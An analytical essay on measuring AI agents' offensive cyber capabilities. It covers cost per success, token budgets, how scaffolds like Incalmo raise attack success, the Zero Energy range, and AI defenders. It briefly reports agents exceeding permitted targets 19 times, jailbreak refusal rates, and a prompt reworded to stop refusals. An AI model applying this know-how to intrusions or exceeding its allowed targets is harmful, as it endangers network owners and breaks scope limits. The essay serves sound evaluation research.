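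Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* calculates the cost per success for two of the company's own challenges. On one involving misuse of a cryptographic scheme, a model succeeded in 1.7% of runs at $3.81 per run, or $224 per success. On another, which required moving through a network and exploiting a known vulnerability, it succeeded in 4.16% of runs at $40.18 per run, or $965 per success. Irregular argues that testers should treat such challenges as practically solved, since many attackers could afford these sums.

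The estimates are rough, however, because they depend on very few successes. A rate of 4.16% could mean one success in 24 runs or two in 48. If it was one in 24, the Wilson interval for the success rate is about 0.7% to 20%, and the cost per success could range from $200 to $5,400.

Cost per success usually falls and then rises as the budget grows. This invented example has ten runs of one task. Three would succeed after spending $20, $30 and $40, and the other seven would never succeed:

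| Cap per run | Total cost | Successes | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $100 | 0 | none |
| $20 | $200 | 1 | $200 |
| $30 | $290 | 2 | $145 |
| $40 | $370 | 3 | $123 |
| $60 | $510 | 3 | $170 |
| $100 | $790 | 3 | $263 |

With a very low cap, the tester pays for ten runs and gets no successes. Raising the cap to $40 lets the slower successful runs finish. Above $40, all the extra money goes to runs in which the model has made a fatal mistake or met a problem it can't solve. AISI and Irregular both found this pattern on their difficult challenges.

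Stopping runs earlier can greatly reduce the cost per success. In Irregular's network challenge, successful runs cost $7.15 on average, compared with $40.18 for all runs, because most of the spending went on failed runs that continued to the 1,000-turn limit. If every success had cost exactly $7.15, stopping all runs at that amount would have cut the cost per success from $965 to about $172.

AISI suggests that testers look for the dip to avoid overspending. This is good advice for estimating what an attack would cost, but risky for finding out what a model can do. *Beyond Success Rate* reports that raising the cap for DeepSeek v4 Flash on Cybench from $0.80 to $2.10 per run increased its success rate from 76.1% to 86.4%. The lower cap was more economical, at about $0.34 per successful run against $0.48. (The paper's own figures, $1.03 and $1.45, are three times higher because it divides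 the cost of three runs per challenge by the average number of challenges solved in one.) But the higher cap produced 12 more successes, for about $1.54 extra each. A tester who stopped at the lower cap would have missed them, and that price would hardly deter an attacker.

Irregular also acknowledges that the measure has limits. Prices change, so token counts should accompany the dollar figures. Attackers may have better or worse tools than the testers. Cost matters less when a failed attempt would alert the target. If a model never succeeds, there is no cost per success, and only the amount spent can be reported. A failure after spending $10,000 is much stronger evidence that the model can't do the task than a failure after spending $2.

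### A low fixed cap or a curve

Besides delaying saturation, AISI's cap of 2.5 million tokens helps in tracking a trend, because it keeps horizons comparable over time and makes tests cheap to repeat on every new model. But newer models need fewer tokens for the same work, so they can do more within the same cap. On challenges of average difficulty, the regression in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* implies that the newest model wrote about a quarter as many tokens per solution as the oldest. Under a tight cap, part of the apparent growth in ability therefore comes from using fewer tokens. The cap also hides progress on tasks that only the newest models can solve, when they need more tokens than it allows.

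The alternative is to report the score at every budget. METR (2026), a research non-profit, treats the score as a function of the budget, which can be measured in money, time or tokens. It usually draws agents' curves as flattening sooner than people's. If that is right, an agent can beat a human expert on a small budget and lose on a large one, and a score at a single budget would not show both results.

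Plotting a curve still requires testers to choose a unit for the budget, and the choice can favour one model over another. With a cap of $2.10 per run on Cybench, DeepSeek v4 Flash made an average of 145 tool calls and GPT-5.5 made 21. A dollar cap allows a cheaper model to do far more work, while a token cap would stop it sooner.

The part of a curve at the highest token budgets may also be based on fewer runs. In AISI's April 2026 chart for The Last Ones, Claude Opus 4.5 had 15 runs up to 10 million tokens but only 5 up to 100 million. Its average could shift at 10 million tokens just because the group of runs changed.

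Despite these problems, a curve is better where testers can afford it, because it includes the score at the low cap. A single run with a high limit gives results for every lower limit, provided the agent doesn't know its budget and so doesn't adjust its pace. Testers can still mark the score at 2.5 million tokens to compare it with those of older models, some of which may no longer be available to run again. A fixed cap remains reasonable for frequent, inexpensive checks, but a low score under it is weak evidence that a model is safe.

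AISI now tests models at several token budgets and is trying to define a "minimum informative budget", beyond which a model stops solving new tasks. It also hopes to predict results at large budgets from runs at smaller ones. Many published scores omit the token budget. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* examined 61 sources that described test set-ups for its seven benchmarks, and 42 gave no token limit.

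## How much of a score is due to the scaffold?

A model's score can vary widely with its scaffold, the software around it, even when the tasks and token budget stay the same. In one 2025 experiment, a model broke into 3 of 40 simulated networks with one scaffold and 37 of 40 with another.

### The parts of a scaffold

Zhang and colleagues built a simple scaffold for Cybench in 2024, so it is easy to see what each part does. In the prompt, they describe the challenge, list its files, and tell the model that it is a cybersecurity expert assessing a system's vulnerabilities. They added the statement about expertise after models refused some tasks on ethical grounds in early trials. A sentence in the prompt can therefore change a score without changing the model's capabilities.

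The agent's only tool is a command line on a Kali Linux machine. Its memory holds the original prompt and the last three replies with their outputs. By the tenth round, a finding from the fifth is no longer in memory unless the model has copied it into a later reply. The scaffold therefore requires every reply to include notes: a reflection on the last output, a plan with its current status, reasoning about the next step, and a log of past actions. The reply then ends with a command or an answer. Newer scaffolds often use compaction instead of this short moving window.

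The control loop repeats the cycle of command and output until the model submits an answer or runs out of rounds. A single agent does all of this, while other scaffolds divide the work among several agents.

Even the format of the model's commands can affect the score, because a scaffold can't run a command it doesn't recognise. *Catastrophic Cyber Capabilities Benchmark (3CB)* (2024) treats the format as part of what it tests, and describes one of its agents as "GPT-4o using Markdown" (Markdown is a simple way of marking up text).

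### Single-tool agents, red-team agents, teams and human steering

An agent with a single tool, like the one in Cybench, has to work out everything else for itself. A red-team agent has instructions and tools for attacking networks, such as ways to scan them and keep track of the machines it controls. Sanz-Gómez and colleagues used a one-tool agent for most of CAIBench's challenges and a red-team agent for its ranges, so a model's scores on the two formats come from different scaffolds as well as different types of task.

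In a multi-agent system, each agent has its own role and its own record of the work. D-CIPHER, a scaffold for capture-the-flag challenges, has a planner that decides what to do and one or more executors that issue the commands. It can also use auto-prompting, in which another agent first looks over the challenge and writes the opening prompt. Dividing the work keeps each agent's record short, but the planner depends on what the executors report, so it can't use a password that an executor finds but doesn't report.

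A person can also steer the agent, for example by suggesting another approach when it gets stuck. AISI calls this "task-based probing". It can show that a model which fails alone needs only one hint to succeed, but it doesn't measure how often the model succeeds alone. The result also depends on the person's skill.

Human involvement doesn't guarantee a better result. In the trial of 157 people, RAND found no statistically significant benefit from the AI tools. Claude Code later solved the same challenges with very little guidance, but it used newer models than those in the trial, so the comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from letting the agent work by itself.

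### Four scaffolds on Cybench

Zhang and colleagues tested their two best models with four versions of the Cybench scaffold. The first was the standard version with structured replies. The second removed the notes and asked for nothing except the next command or an answer. The third gave the agent a pseudoterminal, which works like a terminal window that stays open between commands, and the fourth added web search. The table shows how many of the 40 challenges each model solved in at least one of three attempts, first without hints and then with Cybench's guided subtasks:

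| Scaffold | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, no hints | GPT-4o, no hints | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, guided | GPT-4o, guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured replies | 7 | 7 | 7 | 9 |
| Commands only | 6 | 5 | 7 | 6 |
| Pseudoterminal | 8 | 4 | 11 | 8 |
| Web search | 8 | 6 | 8 | 8 |

The pseudoterminal helped Claude 3.5 Sonnet and mostly hurt GPT-4o. In the guided runs, GPT-4o led by two challenges with structured replies, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet led by three with the pseudoterminal. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a more flexible tool can help a model that uses it well, but its added complexity can confuse other models.

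The explanation is plausible, but the numbers are small. Without hints, GPT-4o solved three fewer challenges with the pseudoterminal than with structured replies. Suppose it lost exactly three and gained none. Even if the scaffold made no difference, three changes would all go in the same direction a quarter of the time. Both models are also obsolete, so the table is useful mainly as an early warning that the best scaffold for one model may be a poor choice for another.

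### Better tools and more agents

A larger experiment from April 2026 found that the tools on the agent's machine mattered more than the prompts. *Systematic Capability Benchmarking of Frontier Large Language Models for Offensive Cyber Tasks* tested ten models on the 200 challenges from New York University, using an extended version of D-CIPHER. Replacing an ordinary Ubuntu Linux machine with a Kali machine that had more than 100 security tools preinstalled raised the success rate by 9.5 percentage points, or 19 challenges.

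The gain from using Kali instead of Ubuntu is larger than the difference between the two best models, Claude 4.5 Opus with 59% and Gemini 3 Pro with 52%. If both models gained the same amount from Kali, a tester who ran Claude on Ubuntu and Gemini on Kali would have ranked Gemini first.

The extra help for the agents did much less. Auto-prompting and tips for each category of challenge often lowered the score when the machine already had good tools. Pairing models of different strength as planner and executor brought no meaningful benefit and did worse than using one model in both roles. This last result doesn't show whether a planner with executors does better than a single agent, because both setups split the work between a planner and executors.

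Other evidence on that question is contradictory. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) compares D-CIPHER with EnIGMA, which gives a single agent interactive tools. On the New York University challenges, the published results are 19.0% for D-CIPHER and 13.5% for EnIGMA, and the survey attributes the difference to D-CIPHER's three agents. But when *CTFusion* (2026) ran both scaffolds itself, EnIGMA did better with all three models tested, by 5.0 points with GPT-4.1, 4.4 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1.7 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

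*CTFusion* is the better evidence on which scaffold is stronger because it ran each model in both, whereas the survey takes its figures from separate papers, which may have differed in budget, prompts or number of attempts. But the advantage in *CTFusion* is modest. Its percentages for the New York University challenges, such as 19.44% and 10.56%, are multiples of 1/180, so it probably used about 180 of the 200 challenges, and a gap of 1.7 points would be three challenges. Neither comparison isolates the effect of the number of agents, since the two scaffolds also differ in their tools and prompts.

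### The 2.6-fold difference in CAIBench

Sanz-Gómez and colleagues report in CAIBench that a good match between model and scaffold can change results in attack-and-defence contests by a factor of up to 2.6. This figure comes from four matches of 20 minutes each. CAI, a scaffold from Alias Robotics, used the company's own model, alias1, and played one match against each of four rivals:

- Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5
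- OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5-Codex
- Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro
- Qwen Code with a Qwen3 model.

Every match used the same two services, both rated very easy. Each side had one agent for attack and one for defence.

The model and scaffold changed together in every match, so the results can't show how much each contributed. To measure the effect of a good match between model and scaffold, the researchers would have had to run the same model in several scaffolds.

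The factor of 2.6 also overstates CAI's lead in the matches. It compares CAI's best scores from four matches, 751 points in total, with the score of the next-best rival, which played only once. Each side's share of the points in a match is a fairer measure. Claude Code and Codex each won 42.6% against CAI, so CAI won 57.4%, or about 1.35 times as many points. CAI won by more against the two weaker rivals.

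A few events can decide such a short match. Agents earn 100 points for a user's flag, 200 for an administrator's flag, and 13 per round for keeping a service running. A factor of 2.6 means a gap of about 460 points, roughly the value of two or three flags.

Another comparison in CAIBench makes the scaffold's contribution even less certain. Alias1 and GPT-5 competed on ten services, both using the CAI scaffold. Alias1 won on two, tied on four and lost on four. Its two wins were on the same two services that the researchers used to compare scaffolds, so alias1 could beat an OpenAI model there without a better scaffold. The 2.6-fold figure is best read as the result of a small contest between products, run by the company that makes one of them.

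### Incalmo on 40 networks

The evidence for a large scaffold effect is much stronger on ranges. Singer, Lucas and colleagues (2025) tested *Incalmo*, a scaffold that separates planning an attack from carrying it out. The model chooses from five high-level tasks, such as scanning a network, moving to another machine or copying data out. Ordinary software with built-in security knowledge then turns each choice into commands. Incalmo also records which machines the agent has found and which routes are open, so the model can look these up instead of searching a long history.

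The researchers built 40 simulated networks of 22 to 50 hosts, some modelled on real breaches. Each contained valuable targets, such as databases or important machines. They tested Claude Sonnet 4 with Incalmo and with a second scaffold, which consisted of an ordinary command line and a prompt written with a security expert. Each scaffold had five trials per network, each lasting up to 75 minutes.

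| Result with Sonnet 4 | Command line | Incalmo |
|---|---|---|
| At least one target in at least one trial | 3 networks | 37 networks |
| At least one target in every trial | 0 networks | 28 networks |
| All targets, counting the five trials together | 0 networks | 9 networks |

The first row is the result that Singer and colleagues emphasise. It counts a network as a success if the agent reached at least one target in at least one of five trials, so "37 out of 40" doesn't mean that the agent took over 37 whole networks. In some trials the model stopped after reaching one target, although it could have seen from Incalmo's records that others remained. Even so, the difference between the scaffolds is very large on every row, and luck can't plausibly explain it.

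The researchers had chosen the command line for comparison because it did best in a preliminary test of several systems on ten of the networks. Another system in that test, PentestGPT, suggests commands for a person to enter. It made little progress when the researchers entered its commands by hand, but they were only carrying out the model's plan, and an expert steering the agent might have corrected it.

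### Which part of Incalmo made the difference

Singer and colleagues then removed parts of Incalmo and repeated the tests on those ten networks. With Incalmo intact, each of ten models succeeded on six to nine networks. When they replaced the five high-level tasks with 19 smaller actions, such as reading a file, no model succeeded on any network. Removing access to the records had a smaller effect, and models succeeded on one to five fewer networks.

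Another test, on three networks, used Claude Sonnet 3.5 instead of the ordinary software to carry out the tasks. Sonnet 3.5 failed on all three networks when it did all five kinds of task, but succeeded on all three when it took over only moving between machines. The test limited it to ten interactions per task, so a higher limit might have helped. Still, the results suggest that the model could plan an attack and carry out some of the tasks, but depended on the software for the rest.

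The 37 successes therefore show what Sonnet 4 can achieve with software that can already exploit the weaknesses in these networks. They don't show that Sonnet 4 could write the exploits itself. Anthropic, where Lucas works, acknowledges that some of Incalmo's tools were made specifically for the test scenarios, and that attacks on real networks would need new ones.

Singer and colleagues conclude that Incalmo's design matters more than model size. Their results support this for the models of the time, since small models with Incalmo did better than large models with a command line on nine of the ten networks. But a more capable model might need less help from the scaffold, and Anthropic tested this with a later model.

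### Do newer models still need the help?

Claude Sonnet 3.5 failed without Incalmo on a simulation of the 2017 data breach at the credit agency Equifax. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded there in two of five trials with only a command line and the standard tools on Kali Linux. Five trials are too few to estimate its reliability precisely, since the result is compatible with a true success rate from about 12% to 77%. On five of the nine ranges in the test, Sonnet 4.5 still made no meaningful progress without Incalmo.

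A test from September 2026 found one model that didn't need a scaffold and another that gained a great deal from one. The consulting firm Booz Allen gave 18 models an attacking machine and no supporting software. Its *Cyber Weapon Index* (2026) combines their scores for finding vulnerabilities and for attacking a network. According to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking*, Claude Mythos led with 80 points and was the only model to complete the whole attack. Claude Sonnet 5 came 15th with 13 points. Sonnet 5 "rivalled" Mythos when Booz Allen gave it a scaffold for attacking networks.

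So Mythos could do without a special scaffold, on this network at least, while a weaker model from the same period could use one to close most of the gap with Mythos. Testers who run only the strongest model might conclude that scaffolds no longer matter and underestimate what weaker models can do.

The comparison doesn't show that Sonnet 5 is the equal of Mythos, because only Sonnet 5 had the scaffold and Mythos might have gained from it too. Booz Allen sells products that defend against AI attacks, so it has a commercial interest in showing that ordinary models are dangerous. It claims more broadly, in *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), that testing models in isolation "materially understates the risk". The Incalmo results independently support this claim, at least for models that can't finish an attack alone.

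### When the ranking reverses

An invented example shows how far the choice of scaffold can change a comparison. Two models attempt the same large set of challenges with the same budget, first with a single command line and then with a planner and executors:

| | Single command line | Planner and executors |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40% | 45% |
| Model B | 30% | 60% |

Model A's 40% supports the claim that A can solve at least about 40% of these challenges with a very basic scaffold. It doesn't support the claim that A can't solve the rest, and the 45% in the next cell shows that A can solve some of them. Model B's 30% likewise shows only what B can do with a command line. B reaches 60% with the other scaffold, and even that may not be its limit, since a third scaffold might do better.

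Two models in the same column can be compared fairly to the extent that they were tested under the same conditions. Model A does better with the command line and model B does better with the planner, so neither is better in general.

Comparisons across both rows and columns are the hardest to interpret. If one laboratory publishes A's 40% with a command line and another publishes B's 60% with a different scaffold, the scaffold's share of the 20-point gap depends on which change is counted first. Starting from A's score, changing the scaffold first adds 5 points and changing the model then adds 15. Changing the model first subtracts 10 points and changing the scaffold then adds 30. The scaffold is worth 5 points to A and 30 to B, so no single value, including the 17.5-point average, describes its effect on both models.

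A tester needs all four cells to discover this. Many published comparisons have only one cell per model, including those in AgentCyberRange, which paired each model with a particular coding agent. These comparisons rank combinations of model and scaffold, even if they list only the models' names.

### One common scaffold or the best for each model

With a common scaffold, testers can compare models without also changing the software around them. *Reveree* (2026), a method for diagnosing how agents do reverse engineering, holds the D-CIPHER scaffold fixed so that differences in the results come from the model or the prompting. Testers can also use a common scaffold to repeat a test on each new model and follow progress over time.

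Testing every model with the same scaffold can still favour some of them. A scaffold's designers usually adjust it until it works well with the models they have, and another model may need a different format or handle the tools badly. When Singer and colleagues tried DeepSeek and Llama 3 models with their command-line systems, the models didn't follow the instructions and couldn't run commands correctly. A score of zero in this situation is weak evidence that a model lacks security knowledge. *Systematic Capability Benchmarking* also notes that its own ranking partly reflects how well each model works with the tools and connections.

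A scaffold shared by several models often needs exceptions. Zhang and colleagues limited each reply in Cybench to 2,000 tokens, but o1-preview often returned nothing under that limit, so they allowed it 32,768. Keeping the original limit would have given o1-preview an unreasonably low score, but raising it for one model made the test conditions less equal.

The alternative is to look for the best scaffold for each model, which gives a better idea of what a determined attacker could achieve. If score(m, s) is the true success rate of model m with scaffold s on a given set of tasks and budget, then the model's ceiling is the highest score over all possible scaffolds:

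ceiling(m) = maximum over s of score(m, s) ≥ score(m, s₀)

Here s₀ is the scaffold the tester happened to use. Because of the inequality, a score from weak elicitation is a lower bound. A genuine success with a poor scaffold proves that the model can succeed, but a failure may be due to the scaffold. Better elicitation can raise the bound but not lower it, because an attacker can always go back to the simpler scaffold.

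The inequality applies to true success rates, but a measured score can be too high by luck. If the scaffold contains exploits or expert knowledge, as Incalmo does, the bound is for the model with that help, and an attacker without it may do worse. For a developer deciding whether a model needs safeguards, a high score is therefore good evidence of danger if attackers could get similar software, while a low score from one basic scaffold is only weak evidence that the model is safe.

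Trying several scaffolds and reporting only the best score also inflates the result. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of solving each of 40 challenges, whichever of five scaffolds it uses. If a tester runs every scaffold once on every challenge and publishes only the highest score, that score will average about 59%. Testers can avoid this by choosing the scaffold on one set of challenges and measuring the score on another. They should also say how many scaffolds they tried, because the better of two scaffolds may not be close to the best available.

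For most purposes, the most useful report gives each model's score with a common scaffold, which is better for ranking models, and with the best scaffold found for that model, which is better for judging risk. If the two scores are far apart, the model probably depends heavily on its scaffold, and its score may rise again when somebody writes a better one.

Testers usually can't afford to try every scaffold with every model. Singer and colleagues calculated that running nine systems with ten models on all 40 networks, five times each, could cost $270,000 and take 937 days. They instead compared the systems on ten networks, then ran only the best combination of existing system and model on all 40 to compare it with Incalmo. Starting with a small sample is sensible, but a scaffold that does badly with the models tested may still be the best one for an untested model.

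## How do starting access and defences change a range result?

The designer of a range decides much of the attack's difficulty before the agent starts. Access to the inside of the network, working credentials, planted weaknesses, an internet connection and disabled safeguards all tend to raise the score. Hardened machines and active defenders lower it. Monitoring affects the score only if a person or program responds to the alerts or the tester subtracts points for them.

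### Where the agent starts

Attacks on AISI's ranges start with initial access to the network, so the agent doesn't have to break in. Suppose an agent gets into a network from outside in 20% of its attempts, and reaches the goal in 60% of the attempts that get that far. Its success rate is 0.2 × 0.6 = 12% from outside and 60% from inside. The 60% figure is useful to a company worried about a dishonest employee or a stolen laptop, but it greatly overstates the risk from an attacker who starts on the internet.

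Credentials are a form of access separate from network position. An agent with an employee's password can log in and read whatever that employee can, while an agent that can only reach the machines has to find or guess a password first. A score is hard to interpret unless the tester states where in the network the agent started and which accounts it had.

### Planted weaknesses, the internet and safeguards

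A planted attack path is a chain of weaknesses that the designer builds into a range, leading all the way to the goal. It guarantees that the range has a solution, but it also makes the attack easier. Without a planted path, the agent has to find flaws that nobody put there on purpose, and a score of zero may just mean that no route exists.

With an internet connection, an agent can download tools and look up known flaws. AISI allowed this when it compared seven models on two ranges over 122 runs, because a capable human attacker would also be online. But the agent may also find a published solution, which would inflate its score, or reach systems outside the range. In an AISI test that began in July 2026, agents went beyond the permitted targets 19 times, according to OpenAI.

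Testers usually switch off a developer's safeguards because they want to know everything the model can do, including tasks the public version would refuse. The safeguards can make a large difference. SecurityWeek reports that GPT-6 Astra declined 91.5% of cyber-related jailbreak attempts (prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions) in OpenAI's own tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

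Nobody can calculate a protected model's range score from such a refusal rate, because a run involves hundreds of requests and the safeguards could interrupt any of them. If they stopped 1% of requests at random and each stop ended the run, about 5% of runs with 300 requests would finish. The real figure could be much higher, because a persistent attacker might reword a refused request and carry on. Testers would have to run the range again with the safeguards on to measure the protected model's score.

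A score measured without safeguards will also stay relevant after developers improve their safeguards, because people who download an open-weight model can remove its restrictions. According to Help Net Security, Peter Haigh of the NCSC expects open-weight models to match the Astra models' cyber skills during 2027, based on AISI's estimate that open-weight models lag the best models by four to six months.

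### The Zero Energy test

AISI published its results for the Zero Energy range on 1 December 2026. Zero Energy is a much harder target than The Last Ones, which AISI describes as a small, weakly defended company network. Employees of Zero Energy's fictional company use single sign-on, and administrators have a dedicated workstation for their most sensitive work. The machines sign or encrypt their traffic to one another and run endpoint protection, software that automatically blocks suspicious activity.

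The agent had no internet access, as well as no credentials and no hints. AISI tested three OpenAI models without their cyber safeguards:

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |

Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that an unrelated infrastructure problem cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. Counting that run as a failure would only lower the success rate to 92%. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures became more informative once the newer models had succeeded, because until then nobody knew for certain that the range could be solved.

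AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range. The Astra models formed hypotheses about how the hardened services worked, designed experiments to test those hypotheses, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour on its earlier ranges.

### Do the caveats undermine the result?

The most serious caveat is that AISI had misconfigured the range's router, so the agent could make its connections look as if they came from inside the network. This let the agent reach protected services and the domain controllers (the servers that manage accounts) directly from its own machine, although AISI had intended it to take over the outward-facing machines first. AISI now describes the test as one of "assumed compromise", meaning it shows what an attacker can do after getting in.

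The 12 successes in 12 runs are therefore evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra can start inside such a network with no password and take control of a well-protected part of it, but not that it can break in from outside. Real companies also misconfigure routers, so an attacker might have the same luck, but AISI designed the range to measure how a model performs without it. The next version will have stronger isolation and will test outside and inside starts separately.

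AISI had to turn off some Windows protections, including Credential Guard. Turning off Credential Guard may well have helped the models, because attackers often use stolen credentials to move through Windows networks. AISI reports no runs with it on, so the size of the effect is unknown.

The machines' software lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. This probably helped the models less, because they had no internet access and could not look up flaws made public since their training.

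Endpoint protection was running, but no person or AI investigated what it found. A security operations centre, a team that watches for intrusions, would have had a median of 15 hours to notice GPT-6.2 Astra and 42 hours to notice GPT-6 Astra. The result does not show whether such a team would have noticed either model in time.

Other differences from a real company could make an attack easier or harder. The network was small and entirely on the company's premises, while most organisations use cloud services to manage their accounts. It also had no real users who might fall for a fraudulent email or report something odd. The agent only had to gain administrative control, and didn't have to find or remove valuable data or disrupt the business.

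These caveats matter much less when comparing models, because GPT-5.6 Sol presumably faced the same network with the same faulty router and still failed every time. The evidence that the Astra models are much better at this kind of attack is therefore stronger than the evidence about how they would do against a real company.

Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra could exploit serious flaws in a range of targets but could not successfully attack fully hardened ones. This doesn't contradict AISI's result, because the two organisations built different targets and "hardened" has no standard definition. A list of the protections that were turned on is more informative than the word "hardened".

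### AISI's minimum and the NCSC's warning

AISI regards the result as a minimum. It thinks the models can probably do more than it measured, since a better scaffold, a larger budget or a person steering the agent could improve the results. Haigh has warned against taking the results as proof that AI can reliably break into hardened organisations, and adds in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* that they are no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

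Both readings are right, because AISI's minimum is for what the models can do on this network under these conditions, while Haigh's warning is about other networks, where a defender might respond, the router might work properly and the safeguards might be on. A result can be a minimum for a model's skill and still overestimate the model's chances of success against a particular company.

Haigh noted that Zero Energy's simulated network may also be more secure than many real ones, so he urged organisations to strengthen their defences despite the caveats. The range's lack of a security team matters most when applying the result to large companies that have one. It offers little reassurance to a small firm with old software and nobody watching its alerts.

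### Automated defenders in Dynamic Cyber Ranges

AISI's earlier ranges had no active defenders, and RAND was among those calling for ranges to include them. After testing Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, AISI planned to add endpoint detection and real-time incident response, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*.

In the same month, *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) reported experiments in which one AI agent attacked a network while others defended it. The attacker always used Claude Opus 4.6, and the defenders used either the same model or alias2-mini, a smaller model from Alias Robotics. The researchers conclude that the defenders cut the attacker's success to between 0 and 55%. Most of the researchers work for Alias Robotics, which sells such defenders, and three work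 for CYBER RANGES, which sells ranges and supplied two of the networks.

The first experiments used two networks from MHBench, an open-source range platform, with 60 minutes for each attack. The researchers tried three arrangements: a defender on one important machine, a separate defender on every machine, and a single central defender with full control of all the machines. The table shows how many flags the attacker captured when Opus 4.6 was defending:

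| Defence | Network of 6 hosts | Network of 30 hosts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 of 6 | 20 of 30 |
| One machine | 4 of 6 | 18, 20 or 21 of 30, depending on the machine |
| Every machine | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 |
| Central defender | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 |

Defending a single machine barely helped on the larger network, because the attacker could use any of nine other web servers with the same flaw. The central defender did as well as thirty separate ones, and its model fees were $1.31 instead of $63.

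On the larger network, however, the defenders stopped the attack by setting firewalls to reject connections, which made every server unreachable. They lost no points for this because the score counted only captured flags. A real company that did the same to its web servers would also cut off its customers. Attack-and-defence contests avoid this problem by requiring teams to keep their services running, and defended ranges need a similar rule.

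The researchers then used two larger networks from CYBER RANGES and counted the machines the attacker fully controlled. The defender knew the layout of the network, had administrator passwords and started 30 minutes before the attacker. The attacker had only its own machine and the addresses of the outward-facing systems. A real defender would also know its own network, but might not have that head start.

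On the first network, a simulated technology company, the attacker took over 11 of 13 machines in about 4 hours when there was no defender. When Opus 4.6 defended the network, the attacker took over 6 machines in about 12 hours, including the one that controlled all the company's accounts. Opus 4.6 had changed the accounts' passwords but left the default passwords on the monitoring system. The attacker logged in to that system and found one of the new passwords in its records.

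When alias2-mini defended the same network, the attacker again took over 11 machines, in 4 hours and 45 minutes. This defender detected the attacker after about 20 minutes, compared with about 2 hours for Opus 4.6. The paper describes this as ten times faster, though these rounded times differ by a factor of six. The early warning didn't help, because the defender didn't change the important passwords and locked itself out of its own machine four hours into the exercise.

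The second network simulated a healthcare provider and a government agency. Without a defender, the attacker needed about 48 hours over several sessions to take it over. Against either defender, the attacker took over no machines before the researchers stopped the exercise, which was after about 7 hours with Opus 4.6 and 5 hours with alias2-mini.

Opus 4.6 clearly contributed to this result. It detected the attack after 32 minutes and blocked the attacker's address on the relevant machines within the next 16 minutes. Alias2-mini did much less, because it set up firewall rules on its own machine instead of the company's firewalls and watched the wrong part of the network. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues attribute the attacker's failure mainly to strong passwords and other protections that were in place from the start.

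### How strong is the 0 to 55% finding?

The 55% upper figure apparently comes from the technology company, where the attacker took over 6 machines with Opus 4.6 defending and 11 without a defender (6/11 = 55%). The range of 0 to 55% therefore leaves out the results where the defence was weaker. By the same calculation, when only one machine was defended, the attacker reached 67% of its undefended score on the small MHBench network and 90 to 105% on the large one. With Alias2-mini defending the technology company, it reached 100%.

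Even the 55% may be partly due to chance. The researchers attacked the undefended technology company twice and compared the defended run with the more successful attempt. In the other attempt, partly because some workstations crashed, the attacker took over only 6 machines, the same number as when Opus 4.6 was defending. The defended run lasted 12 hours, more than twice as long as either undefended attempt. This is better evidence that the defender helped, but it still comes from a single run.

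The paper's measure of defensive success, the share of all flags that the attacker failed to capture, can also give a positive score to a defender that had no effect. On the 30-host network without a defender, the attacker captured 20 flags and missed 10. The result was the same when a defender guarded a database that the attacker never reached, but the defender scored 33%. Subtracting the score from the undefended run would have reduced this to zero.

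The experiments support a narrower claim, that a well-placed defender with full access and a head start can sometimes stop an attacker that would otherwise succeed. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues also argue that defended ranges will remain difficult as models improve, because defenders will improve along with attackers. They may be right, but scores from different years would then be harder to compare, because an attacker could become much more dangerous to companies with older defences without scoring any higher.

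Testers can solve this by keeping one version of the defender fixed and adding newer versions alongside it. They also need to avoid defenders so strong that every attacker scores zero, because they can't tell which attackers are better if all of them fail or all of them succeed.

### Including detection in the score

The simplest way to measure detection without a live defender is to install monitoring software and count a run as a success only if the agent reaches the goal before the first alert. This is strict because testers are scoring the run as if a defender always reacts instantly and shuts the attacker out, whereas in ordinary range scoring they treat every run as if nobody ever reacts.

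Most real defenders fall somewhere in between. If they need R hours to shut out an attacker after the first alert, a run succeeds when:

time of reaching the goal < time of first alert + R

With five invented runs, the result depends heavily on R:

| Run | First alert | Goal reached |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 hour | 6 hours |
| 2 | 5 hours | 7 hours |
| 3 | none | 20 hours |
| 4 | 2 hours | 5 hours |
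| 5 | 3 hours | never |

If nobody responds, four of the five runs (80%) succeed. If the defender responds instantly, only run 3 (20%) succeeds. With a response time of 4 hours, runs 2, 3 and 4 (60%) succeed. Testers could publish the full curve of success rate against response time, as some already do for token budgets, and a company could look up the score for its own response time.

Such a curve would be especially useful for Zero Energy. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes. If the agent had triggered its first alert within an hour and a security team had shut it out within the next four hours, all 12 of the model's successful runs would have failed. If the agent had triggered no alerts, the team would have made no difference. The 100% success rate doesn't indicate whether a security team would have stopped the agent.

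The method assumes that the agent would have done the same things with a defender present. But an agent that loses its connection may find another way in, and one that knows it is being watched may be more careful. Tests with live defenders are better for studying these reactions. The results for alias2-mini also show that a quick alert doesn't guarantee an effective response, so a tester who uses the formula should treat R as the time until the attacker is shut out.

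Another option is to subtract a penalty for each alert:

score = steps completed − penalty × number of alerts

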